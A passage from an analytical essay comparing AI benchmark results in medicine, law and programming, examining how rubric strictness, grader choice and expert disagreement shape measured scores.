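| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | April | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 60.5 |
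| Claude Fable 5 | September | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 63.4 |

OpenAI's general models gained about two points in the seven months between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), then 15 points in the next six months. Progress on hard clinical questions seems to have been uneven, although differences in how OpenAI ran the tests could explain some of the 15-point gain.

Doctors can score 43.7% without getting most clinical questions wrong, because the rubrics reward a thorough written reply. OpenAI acknowledged when it launched the first HealthBench that doctors don't usually write chat-style answers, as The Decoder reported. A doctor asked about a drug interaction may give only the right dose, while the model adds warning signs, follow-up and alternatives, some of which earn points. On the other hand, selecting cases that expose models' weaknesses should lower the models'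 scores, which makes their lead over the physicians more impressive.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells models to health care companies. It chose the cases, wrote the scoring rules, and released the test alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which got the best score and is free for verified US clinicians. The product runs on GPT-5.4, which also grades the test. A company that chooses its own test is likely to choose one that rewards what its product does well. This doesn't make the scores false, and other companies can rerun the test because it is public.

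Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that sells medical AI software, found that their system's score depended on such choices. The system combines several Gemini models with 14 medical tools, including literature search and a drug safety check. It scored 62.7% when GPT-5.4 graded the answers and 65.9% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 43.8% in OpenAI's test. An earlier version of the system scored five or six points higher when it was shown the full conversation instead of only the last message. In 115 of the 525 cases, the last message is a follow-up, such as a request to put the previous answer in a table.

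OpenAI partly addressed the worry about automatic graders in a June 2026 study. One group of physicians wrote replies to health conversations, and a separate panel of doctors compared them with models' replies. OpenAI reports that, across 3,500 reviewed replies, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on criteria including accuracy, completeness and communication, and found that the model missed warning signs less often. The doctors' ratings are better evidence than another model's, but OpenAI was studying its own model and the study tested written replies.

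InclusionMed's rerun of HealthBench Professional gives some outside support for the recent scores. GPT-6 Astra scored between 61% and 68% on treatment, research and diagnosis questions, in line with OpenAI's 63.4%. Many of the project's collaborators work at Ant Group, a Chinese company that develops its own models, so they have no obvious reason to favor OpenAI. However, the rerun used the same GPT-5.4 grader, so it checks OpenAI's testing but not the grader itself.

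### From chat replies to patient records

Doctors spend much of their time reading records, ordering tests and writing notes. PhysicianBench, another test used in *InclusionMed*, is closer to that work. A model receives an instruction about a patient and works inside a simulated electronic record system, where it has to find information, place orders and document what it did. The test has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total, and a model solves a case only if it passes every checkpoint in that case.

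Models rank very differently on PhysicianBench than on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model on most kinds of question in HealthBench Professional, solved 46% of the PhysicianBench cases and came seventh among the project's ten best models overall. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 62%. Qwen3.8 Max, which had some of the lowest chat scores of the ten, beat Astra with 53%. A company could therefore greatly improve its model's replies to clinicians without making the model as useful in a hospital's record system.

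The all-or-nothing rule counts near misses as failures, as on Vals AI's legal test. The median failure rate was 13% for checkpoints on clinical reasoning and 17% for checkpoints on carrying out actions, such as entering an order. With almost seven checkpoints per case, these failure rates are enough for about half the cases to fail.

Leaving things out seems to be a common weakness. On HealthBench Professional, the ten models did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, with a median pass rate of 66%. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests models on questions about long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance reviewers read. The most accurate model avoided contradicting the record 98.9% of the time, but no model gave a complete answer more than 64.8% of the time, and no model did both on more than 43.9% of tasks. Insurance review differs from patient care,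 but a doctor can make the same sort of mistake by overlooking one line in an old discharge letter.

Models don't do best at the medical skills that are easiest to check. Patient communication had the highest median score on HealthBench Professional, at 69.1%, and medical calculation had the lowest, at 47.0%. Each category has at most about 35 tasks, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the verifiability hypothesis would predict the opposite order.

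### Diagnosis and management

Later findings, such as a biopsy result, can often confirm a diagnosis. A management decision, such as whether to operate or stop a drug, is harder to judge. If a doctor stops a blood thinner and the patient has no stroke, nobody learns what would have happened on the drug. A trial with thousands of patients can show which choice works better on average, but researchers scoring an individual decision usually have to rely on what experts think the doctor should have done.

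Models seem better at diagnosis than at treatment. On HealthBench Professional, all ten models in *InclusionMed* scored higher on diagnosis (median 59.1%) than on treatment (median 53.0%). Eight of the ten showed the same pattern on PhysicianBench but, judging from the percentages, only 7 of its 100 cases were about diagnosis, so one case moves a model's diagnosis score by 14 points. The diagnosis and treatment questions also differ in difficulty, which makes even the HealthBench Professional gap hard to interpret.

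The best evidence on real patients concerns diagnosis. In *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2025) randomly chose nearly 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. They gave o1 and two experienced physicians the same written records from three stages of each patient's care. Other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing who had written them. At the first stage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for about two-thirds of the patients, and the physicians did so for about half. The physicians couldn't examine the patients or ask them anything, which removed part of a doctor's normal advantage.

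Two randomized trials tested whether doctors do better when they can use GPT-4. In the first, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The doctors apparently gained little from the model even though it was better at the task, perhaps because they didn't trust it when it disagreed with them.

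The second trial, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), tested management decisions. In it, 92 physicians worked through five cases, and graders marked their decisions against a rubric that experts had written. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. The model helped more with management than with diagnosis, the opposite of what one might expect if it lacked judgment. The extra time may account for some of the benefit.

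Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same five management cases to o1-preview. Its median score was above 80%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using their usual resources. This is a large gain on a task that depends heavily on judgment, and it came with the first reasoning model, when HealthBench scores had barely begun to rise. Five cases are very few, and a long list of sensible steps may score well on the rubric. But the result makes it hard to argue that reasoning models helped only where a program could check the answer.

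Ordinary people benefit much less from the same models. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, all from 2024, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but chose the right action only 56.3% of the time. People who used the models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Many participants left out information that a good doctor would have asked for.

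### How well the word "lag" fits

Medicine compares least favorably with mathematics in the newest scores. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. On HealthBench Professional, the score rose from 60.5% to 63.4%. Astra therefore closed about 86% of Sol's gap to a perfect score in mathematics, but only 7% in medicine.

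The medical gain is small enough to be noise. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI estimated the noise in most of its tests at a few percentage points and changed several scores after publishing them, including two of Anthropic's on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A score of 100% may not be attainable in medicine, because physicians disagree about what a good answer contains.

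Medicine has lagged in the first sense, at least on these tests. Its main jump on HealthBench came after the one in mathematics, and its latest gain was much smaller. This is modest support for version 1 of the hypothesis. But models still improved quickly in medicine, and the score more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Medicine shows little sign of a lag in the second sense. Models outscored physicians on written replies, on diagnosis from emergency records and on a handful of management cases. In mathematics they have gone further by proving theorems that no mathematician could, but medicine has no obvious equivalent that a model could achieve by writing an answer. The largest gap is in the research, since none of these studies tested whether patients would end up healthier if current models, rather than doctors, saw them over weeks and decided what to do next.

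## Whether law has lagged

Whether law has lagged depends mostly on the test. Vals AI runs three kinds, and the best scores on them in late 2026 ranged from 27% to 89%.

| Test | Task | What earns credit | Best model | Score | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Short questions | Matching the set answer | Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | October 13 |
| Legal Research Bench | Researching a question and writing an answer | Meeting every criterion (about 9 per question) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | November 5 |
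| HLAB-Vals-1.1 | Writing finished documents from a client's files | Meeting every criterion (about 60 per task) | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | November 19 |

The tests also give different impressions of how fast models have improved.

### Short questions with set answers

LegalBench asks models to spot legal issues, recall rules, predict outcomes and interpret contract clauses, among other things. Vals AI's *LegalBench* lists 151 models going back to GPT-3.5, so it is one of the few legal tests that cover the arrival of reasoning models. These are some of OpenAI's results:

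| Model | LegalBench (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 82.2 |
| o1 | 80.4 |
| o3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.0 |

o1 was far ahead of GPT-4o on AIME, but on LegalBench it did no better. Vals AI also ran some models with extended thinking on and off. Thinking added 2.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it cost Claude Sonnet 4 almost a point.

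This is good evidence for version 1 of the verifiability hypothesis, that fields with checkable answers have gained more. But it fits the rest of the hypothesis less well, because LegalBench questions also have set answers.

LegalBench may also have had little room left for improvement. One of its questions asks where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the notice that starts a lawsuit. One model was marked wrong for choosing Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, even though it mentioned Rule 4 as another possibility. A lawyer might reasonably have asked which notice the question meant. If many of the remaining errors are like this, 88.6% could be close to the highest possible score. Vals AI retired its own legal test, *CaseLaw*, as saturated when the best score was only 79.3%.

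### Legal research

For the research test, practicing lawyers wrote questions on eight areas of US law, along with reference answers and rubrics. The AI model can search case law and the web for up to three hours. According to Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, the rubrics list only the points a correct answer must include, and an answer that misses any of them fails.

Two Google models show how much progress LegalBench can miss:

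| Model | LegalBench (%) | Legal Research Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 87.4 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3 | 54.8 |

Gemini gained one point on LegalBench's short questions and 34 on research, so someone who followed only LegalBench would have concluded that legal ability had stalled.

Models did best on questions about how regulations work together, passing 37.8% on average across the models tested. They passed about 26% of questions on interpreting statutes or applying precedents. The hardest questions required reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagree, and models passed only 20.7% of those. Every model did worse on these questions than on the others. Weak judgment could explain this, but these answers may also need to cover more points, which would make them easier to fail under the all-or-nothing rule.

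### Complete pieces of legal work

Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark on May 6, 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 criteria. Each task imitates a partner giving work to a junior lawyer. The instructions average only fifty words, and the model has to work out which of the client's files matter.

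In one task, a buyer is acquiring a fictional software company for $458 million. Some of the company's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which let the other party change or end the contract if the company gets a new owner. The model has to find these clauses among eight major contracts and other papers, then write a memo for the deal team and the board. To pass, the memo must meet all 57 criteria in the rubric, which cover nine issues that the test's creators planted in the files. One criterion requires the memo to state that an exclusive license stops being exclusive after the sale, and another requires it to add up the total financial exposure.

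Harvey keeps a separate set of tasks private so that developers can't train on them. The best published results on private tasks have risen quickly:

| Date (2026) | Tester | Best model | Tasks passed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Harvey | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | not reported |
| July 7 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| November 19 | Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |

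The May figure comes from Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), and the July figure from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). The three testers used different graders and software. Artificial Analysis used a single Gemini model as the grader, left out Harvey's tools for making Word and PowerPoint files, and failed documents with the wrong filename. Vals AI averaged the results of two graders, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It also changed the software to let a model that ran out of room for text condense its notes and continue.

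Before Vals AI's November run, Harvey also removed 17 of the roughly 7,000 criteria in the 120 private tasks because no answer could have met them. One such criterion makes its whole task impossible to pass, so if the 17 were in different tasks, nobody could have scored above 86%. Some of the rise from 7% to 27% is therefore due to a better test. Most of it is probably real, since a ceiling of 86% is too high to explain a score of 7%.

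### Invented facts

A rubric can check that a memo contains the right points without noticing that it also contains a made-up one. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a later version of the test, compares every document with the client's files and fails any task with a material hallucination, meaning an invention that would mislead a reader about something important. This changes the ranking a great deal:

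| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis v1.1 | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

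The OpenAI models rarely invent anything important, and their scores hardly change. The scores of the first three models fall by around half. Muse Spark 1.3, another Meta model, met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any model in the top fifteen entries, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and passed only 8.9% of tasks. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the best score, 20.8%.

Artificial Analysis added the check because Harvey had found, in studies with legal professionals, that hallucinations were a main factor in which documents the professionals preferred. A model trained on a rubric without such a check could learn to add claims freely, as the medical models did in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

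### How 96% of the criteria becomes 27% of the tasks

With 75,000 criteria across 1,250 tasks, the average task has 60. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, and its failures are independent of each other, it passes a task with n criteria with probability

pⁿ

| Criteria met (p) | Tasks passed, 9 criteria | Tasks passed, 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 93.6% | 55% | 2% |
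| 96.3% | 71% | 10% |
| 99% | 91% | 55% |

Work of the same quality would pass seven times as many tasks if each rubric had nine criteria instead of 60. Part of the difference between the research test and Harvey's test may therefore come from rubric length rather than the difficulty of the law.

Gemini 4 Argon passed 27% of the tasks, well above the 10% that independent failures would give, so its failures must cluster in some of the tasks. One reason may be that several criteria can depend on the same clause. In the change-of-control task, each planted issue has between four and nine criteria, so a model that overlooks one clause can fail several at once. Differences in rubric length would also raise the pass rate. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, a model that met each criterion 96.3% of the time would pass about 25% of the tasks even if its failures were independent.

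Gemini 4 Argon failed about two criteria per task on average. It failed none on 27% of tasks, so it failed an average of about three on the rest. The memos for those remaining tasks all count as failures, even though they met about 57 of 60 criteria on average.

The rule also makes late progress look sudden. Raising the share of criteria met from 93.6% to 96.3% removes about two-fifths of the mistakes, but it would raise the share of tasks passed fivefold if each criterion were met or missed independently. The effect was milder in GLM-5.1's legal training.

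### Which figure is closer to a lawyer's standard

Grupen and colleagues argue for the strict rule. They point out that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or surface after the sale. Vals AI adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it looks sound. A client who gets an unchecked memo should care much more about the 27% than the 96%.

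But a partner usually reviews a junior lawyer's memo and asks for changes before it goes to the client. A memo that needs three corrections may save the partner many hours, if the partner can find the mistakes without redoing the whole analysis. The criteria also include severity ratings and formatting choices, and the rule treats a missed formatting choice the same as a missed deal-breaking clause. Harvey, valued at $11 billion according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), sells legal AI, so it may benefit when general models look unready.

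Even the strict score might be too high. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells a competing legal product, warns that yes-or-no criteria can miss failures that an experienced lawyer would notice. A memo might name the right doctrine but apply it badly, or cite a real case that doesn't support the point.

The strict figure seems the better guide to whether a model can work alone, and the criterion figure a rough guide to how much a lawyer would have to fix. None of the three testers reports a score for lawyers, so neither figure shows how a model compares with one. Calling 27% "mostly failing" therefore compares the models with a perfect score, and a careful associate with a deadline might also miss two criteria out of 60.

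Vals AI compared AI products with lawyers on research questions in October 2025. Legal Technology's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* describes a test of 200 questions on US law, given to ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers using traditional research methods. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products were more accurate than the lawyers and scored within four points of each other. ChatGPT therefore did about as well as the products built for law, much as general models did well against clinical tools in medicine.

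The study did not include the leading legal research products, and lawyers who used AI might have beaten both groups. But its result is a reason to be careful when interpreting low AI scores on Legal Research Bench, the later, stricter test. Gemini 3 Flash, released two months after the study, passed only 18.3% of that test's questions. If AI products of about that time were more accurate than lawyers, lawyers working without AI would probably fail many of those questions too.

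A blinded comparison would be more convincing. Experienced partners would grade memos without knowing whether a model or an associate wrote them, and the model and the associate would get the same files and the same chance to revise.

### Strict grading in programming

Programming scores also fall when the grading gets stricter. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025. The changes had all passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real projects. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would have rejected about half. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback. The legal tests have the same limitation.

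*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the maintainer's decision. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, made it harder. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The prompts are informal and leave a good deal for the model to infer. If a prompt describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, a thorough model should fix both. Missing the second bug is much like missing the ninth change-of-control clause.

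Claude Fable 5.2, introduced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 49.1%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an easier coding test, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Under strict grading, the best programming score is therefore much closer to the 27% in law.

The two percentages measure different things, though. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that a FrontierCode attempt scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and otherwise between 70% and 100%, depending on the less important criteria. An average of 49.1% therefore means that between 49% and 70% of attempts passed every blocking criterion. Harvey's test treats every criterion as blocking. Legal scores would be higher if Harvey's lawyers had marked some criteria as optional, and programming scores would be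 lower if FrontierCode required every criterion, so the size of the gap under the same scoring rule is unknown. A different choice of tasks could also change it.

Comparing the same models on both tests avoids some of these problems, because the scales stay fixed while the models vary:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Harvey's test, Vals AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 9.2 |
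| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| Muse Wonder | 24.3 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 12.9 |

The three best models at programming are the three worst at legal work. If a single general ability determined both, the two rankings should have been roughly the same. Bias in the graders can't easily explain the reversal, since Vals AI's two graders came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models did worst. It appears partly because Vals AI doesn't check separately for invented facts. In Artificial Analysis's version, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder are within about a point and a half of each other, so the reversal mostly disappears. Even then, OpenAI's model has a large lead in programming but not in law.

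OpenAI's releases show a similar split. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, a hard programming test, but fell from 48.1% to 39.4% on Legal Research Bench. Some of the fall may be noise, since Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for a score in this range. But legal research clearly saw no gain comparable to the one in programming, which fits the investment account.

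Law lagged behind mathematics when reasoning models arrived, at least on short questions, but models improved rapidly on longer legal tests during 2026. The best models now get most of a legal document right but still can't be trusted to get it all right. That is a serious limitation for a law firm, but it's weak evidence that models are worse than lawyers, and the 2025 research study suggests the opposite.

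## How far disagreement among experts limits measured expertise

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on research-level mathematics problems but only 63.4% on hard requests from clinicians. Part of that gap may come from the tests. Anyone who solves a mathematics problem correctly gets the same answer, but two good doctors may write different reference answers to the same question, and a model can't match both. If that happens often, even a perfect model would score well below 100% in medicine and law, and some of the apparent lag in those fields would come from disagreement among the people who mark the tests.

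### Calculating the ceiling

A *score ceiling* is the highest score that even a perfect expert could expect on a test whose reference answers are uncertain. Suppose each question has two options, one of them right, and each expert independently picks the right one with probability q = 0.8. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

A perfect model always picks the right option, so it matches a single expert's answer whenever that expert is right, which is 80% of the time. If the answer key is instead the majority vote of three experts, the key is right when at least two of them are:

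q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The perfect model now scores 89.6%. With five experts it would score 94.2%, and with a very large panel nearly 100%.

If one expert's answers are used as the answer key, a second expert would score 68% and a perfect model would score 80%. So a model can get a mediocre score on such a test and still be much better than the experts who wrote the key.

Researchers can usually measure how often experts agree (A) but not how often they are right. Under the same assumptions, they can work backwards:

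q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The assumptions are strong, though: each question has exactly one right answer, all the experts are equally good, all the questions are equally hard, and the experts' mistakes are independent. Real experts learn from the same textbooks and share some mistakes. Suppose an outdated guideline leads every expert to the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, their mistakes on the rest are independent, and each expert is still right 80% of the time overall.

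| | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 68% | 82% |
| Perfect model against one expert | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect model against a majority of three | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Perfect model against a very large panel | nearly 100% | 90% |

When experts make the same mistakes, they look more reliable, but the ceiling on measured expertise is lower. Someone who applied the formula to the 82% agreement would conclude that each expert is right 90% of the time, even if shared mistakes produced some of that agreement.

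A flawed model can also score above the ceiling. A model that had learned the outdated guideline could match the large panel on every question, while the perfect model scored 90%. More generally, if a model and an expert each get 30% of two-option questions wrong, their agreement can range from 40%, if they never miss the same question, to 100%, if they miss all the same ones. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) warns that such related errors can bias a medical imaging system's measured performance in either direction.

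### Agreement beyond chance

Experts also agree by luck, and they do so more often when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example with independent mistakes, if each option is right half the time, chance agreement is 50% and κ is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36.

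The physicians who helped build HealthBench seem to agree more often than in the example, but their kappa is almost the same. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 marks from 186 physicians, each recording whether a model's reply met a criterion. The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time. Kappa is therefore about 0.37.

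Kappa can also be low when raters agree on most answers. If two lawyers each pass 95 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 92, kappa is only 0.16, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave nearly all of a model's legal texts high marks, and the paper therefore treats kappa as uninformative on its own.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

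The calculation assumes that a right answer exists and that experts sometimes miss it, in which case adding experts improves the answer key. But some questions have no single right answer. If 60 of 100 competent judges would call a contract term reasonable, asking another hundred won't settle the matter. A model that answers "reasonable" will match a randomly chosen judge 60% of the time, and no other answer would do better. A model could score 100% on a test that used the majority's view as its answer key, but 40 competent judges would be marked wrong.

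In matters of taste, disagreement among experts can set a low ceiling on a model's measured score. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers compared pairs of AI-generated graphic designs. A model that matched the panel wherever the designers had a clear preference, and guessed wherever the vote was close, would score 76.7%, which implies that the vote was close on about 47% of the pairs.

Giving the same expert the same case twice can help distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. An expert with a considered opinion should repeat it, while one who is unsure or careless may not. For breast biopsies, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline cases called atypia. In another study, pathologists who looked at the same atypia slide again agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Much of the disagreement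 about atypia therefore probably comes from inconsistency within each pathologist rather than from rival schools of thought. A panel can average out some of this inconsistency.

### Agreement among doctors

People often cite second opinions as evidence of how much doctors disagree. In a 2017 study, Mayo Clinic researchers compared the original and final diagnoses of 286 patients referred by primary care practices. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed*, the diagnosis stayed the same in 36 cases (12%), became more precise in 188 (66%) and was distinctly different in 62 (21%). James Naessens, who led the study, cautioned that doctors in general are not wrong a fifth of the time, because these patients had conditions serious enough to need another look.

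Other second-opinion studies found more agreement than the 12% suggests. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, the second diagnosis matched the first for 257 of 485 patients (53%). *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review, reports that second opinions confirmed 50% to 57% of diagnoses. It also describes lung cancer patients whose two opinions differed on 9% of diagnoses but 37% of treatment advice. If that pattern is common, tests of treatment decisions have a lower ceiling than tests of diagnosis, which might partly explain the models' weaker scores on treatment.

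None of these figures can be used directin the formula, because the studies measure how often a second evaluation changes the answer rather than how often two doctors with identical information disagree. The second doctor usually sees the patient later, with more test results, and often knows what the first doctor concluded. The patient's disease may also have changed in the meantime.

HealthBench comes closer, since its physicians marked the same replies against the same criteria. Most of their disagreement depended on the particular case, and little of it on how strict each physician was. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

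Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had labeled some of the conversations according to whether they lacked context or involved real medical uncertainty:

| Conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

It is surprising that medical uncertainty made no difference. The likely reason is that physicians who disagree about the best treatment can still agree on whether a reply explained the options honestly. A well-written criterion can therefore avoid a ceiling even when the underlying medical question has no settled answer. (The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.)

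The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, seems about as reliable as another physician. Its macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met") was 0.709 against the physicians' marks. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. Two physicians who agree on 77.5% of marks and each pass 77% of criteria would score about 0.68 against each other.

This disagreement doesn't cap HealthBench scores at 77.5%, though. Physicians mostly disagreed about borderline replies and agreed about clearly good or bad ones. That pattern is partly circular, because Borgohain and Mariathas judged each reply's quality from the same marks. But a perfect reply should rarely be borderline, so it would lose few points to such disagreement. It could lose more if the physician who wrote its rubric wanted something that other physicians consider unnecessary. To measure that effect,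 researchers would need several physicians to write rubrics for the same conversation independently.

### Agreement among judges and lawyers

The best-known evidence from law is *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), in which 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont read the same case files and chose sentences. Twenty of the files were real and represented the courts' ordinary business. In the first, an extortion and racketeering case, sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges were not unanimous on whether the defendant should go to prison.

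In one firearms case, the median sentence included a month in prison, but at least 12 of the 44 judges imposed no prison time. A model that answered "prison" would have agreed with at most 73% of the judges.

Very few judges were consistently harsh or lenient. Most were harsh in some cases and lenient in others, just as the HealthBench physicians differed case by case. Averages hide this kind of disagreement. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that the average sentences of two typical federal judges with comparable caseloads differed by only about 17% in 1986–87.

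The judges in the experiment knew that nobody would serve these sentences, so they may have thought less carefully than usual. But they also read identical reports, whereas in real courts different probation officers may describe similar defendants differently. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the experiment reasonably approximated what happened in court. Differences persist in more recent figures from TRAC, which tracks federal court data. In half of the courthouses it compared, judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more, though these judges were not sentencing identical cases.

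Sentencing gives judges an unusual amount of discretion. Most legal tests for AI are more like law exams than sentencing, but graders disagree about law exams too. *SoK*, a survey of legal grading (Nagl, 2026), describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average.

For grades on a scale, the ceiling has a different formula. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives the standard result that a perfect predictor's correlation with a reference can't exceed the square root of the reference's reliability. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A perfect grader's scores would therefore correlate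 at most 0.76 with a single professor's grades and at most 0.98 with the average of all 17.

The same formula can help evaluate an automatic grader. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German case solutions, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.84, so a grader's correlation with that average can reach at most about 0.92. The automatic grader's correlation was 0.76. *BenGER* correctly describes the grader as within the range of human disagreement, but there is still room for a noticeably better one.

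Averaging helps less when lawyers really disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions, with an average kappa of 0.47. Most of the extra disagreement came from three answers in a situation the grading rules didn't cover. Nagl reports that 22 of 26 AI graders scored these answers at or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. German exam law addresses part of this problem by forbidding examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, but Nagl found no study testing whether automatic graders follow that rule.

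Lawyers agree much more when the criteria are specific. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers reached excellent agreement on whether a model had covered the issues in a court's judgment, though this doesn't mean they agreed that the court was right. On *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, two experts marking the same answers had a kappa of 0.589.

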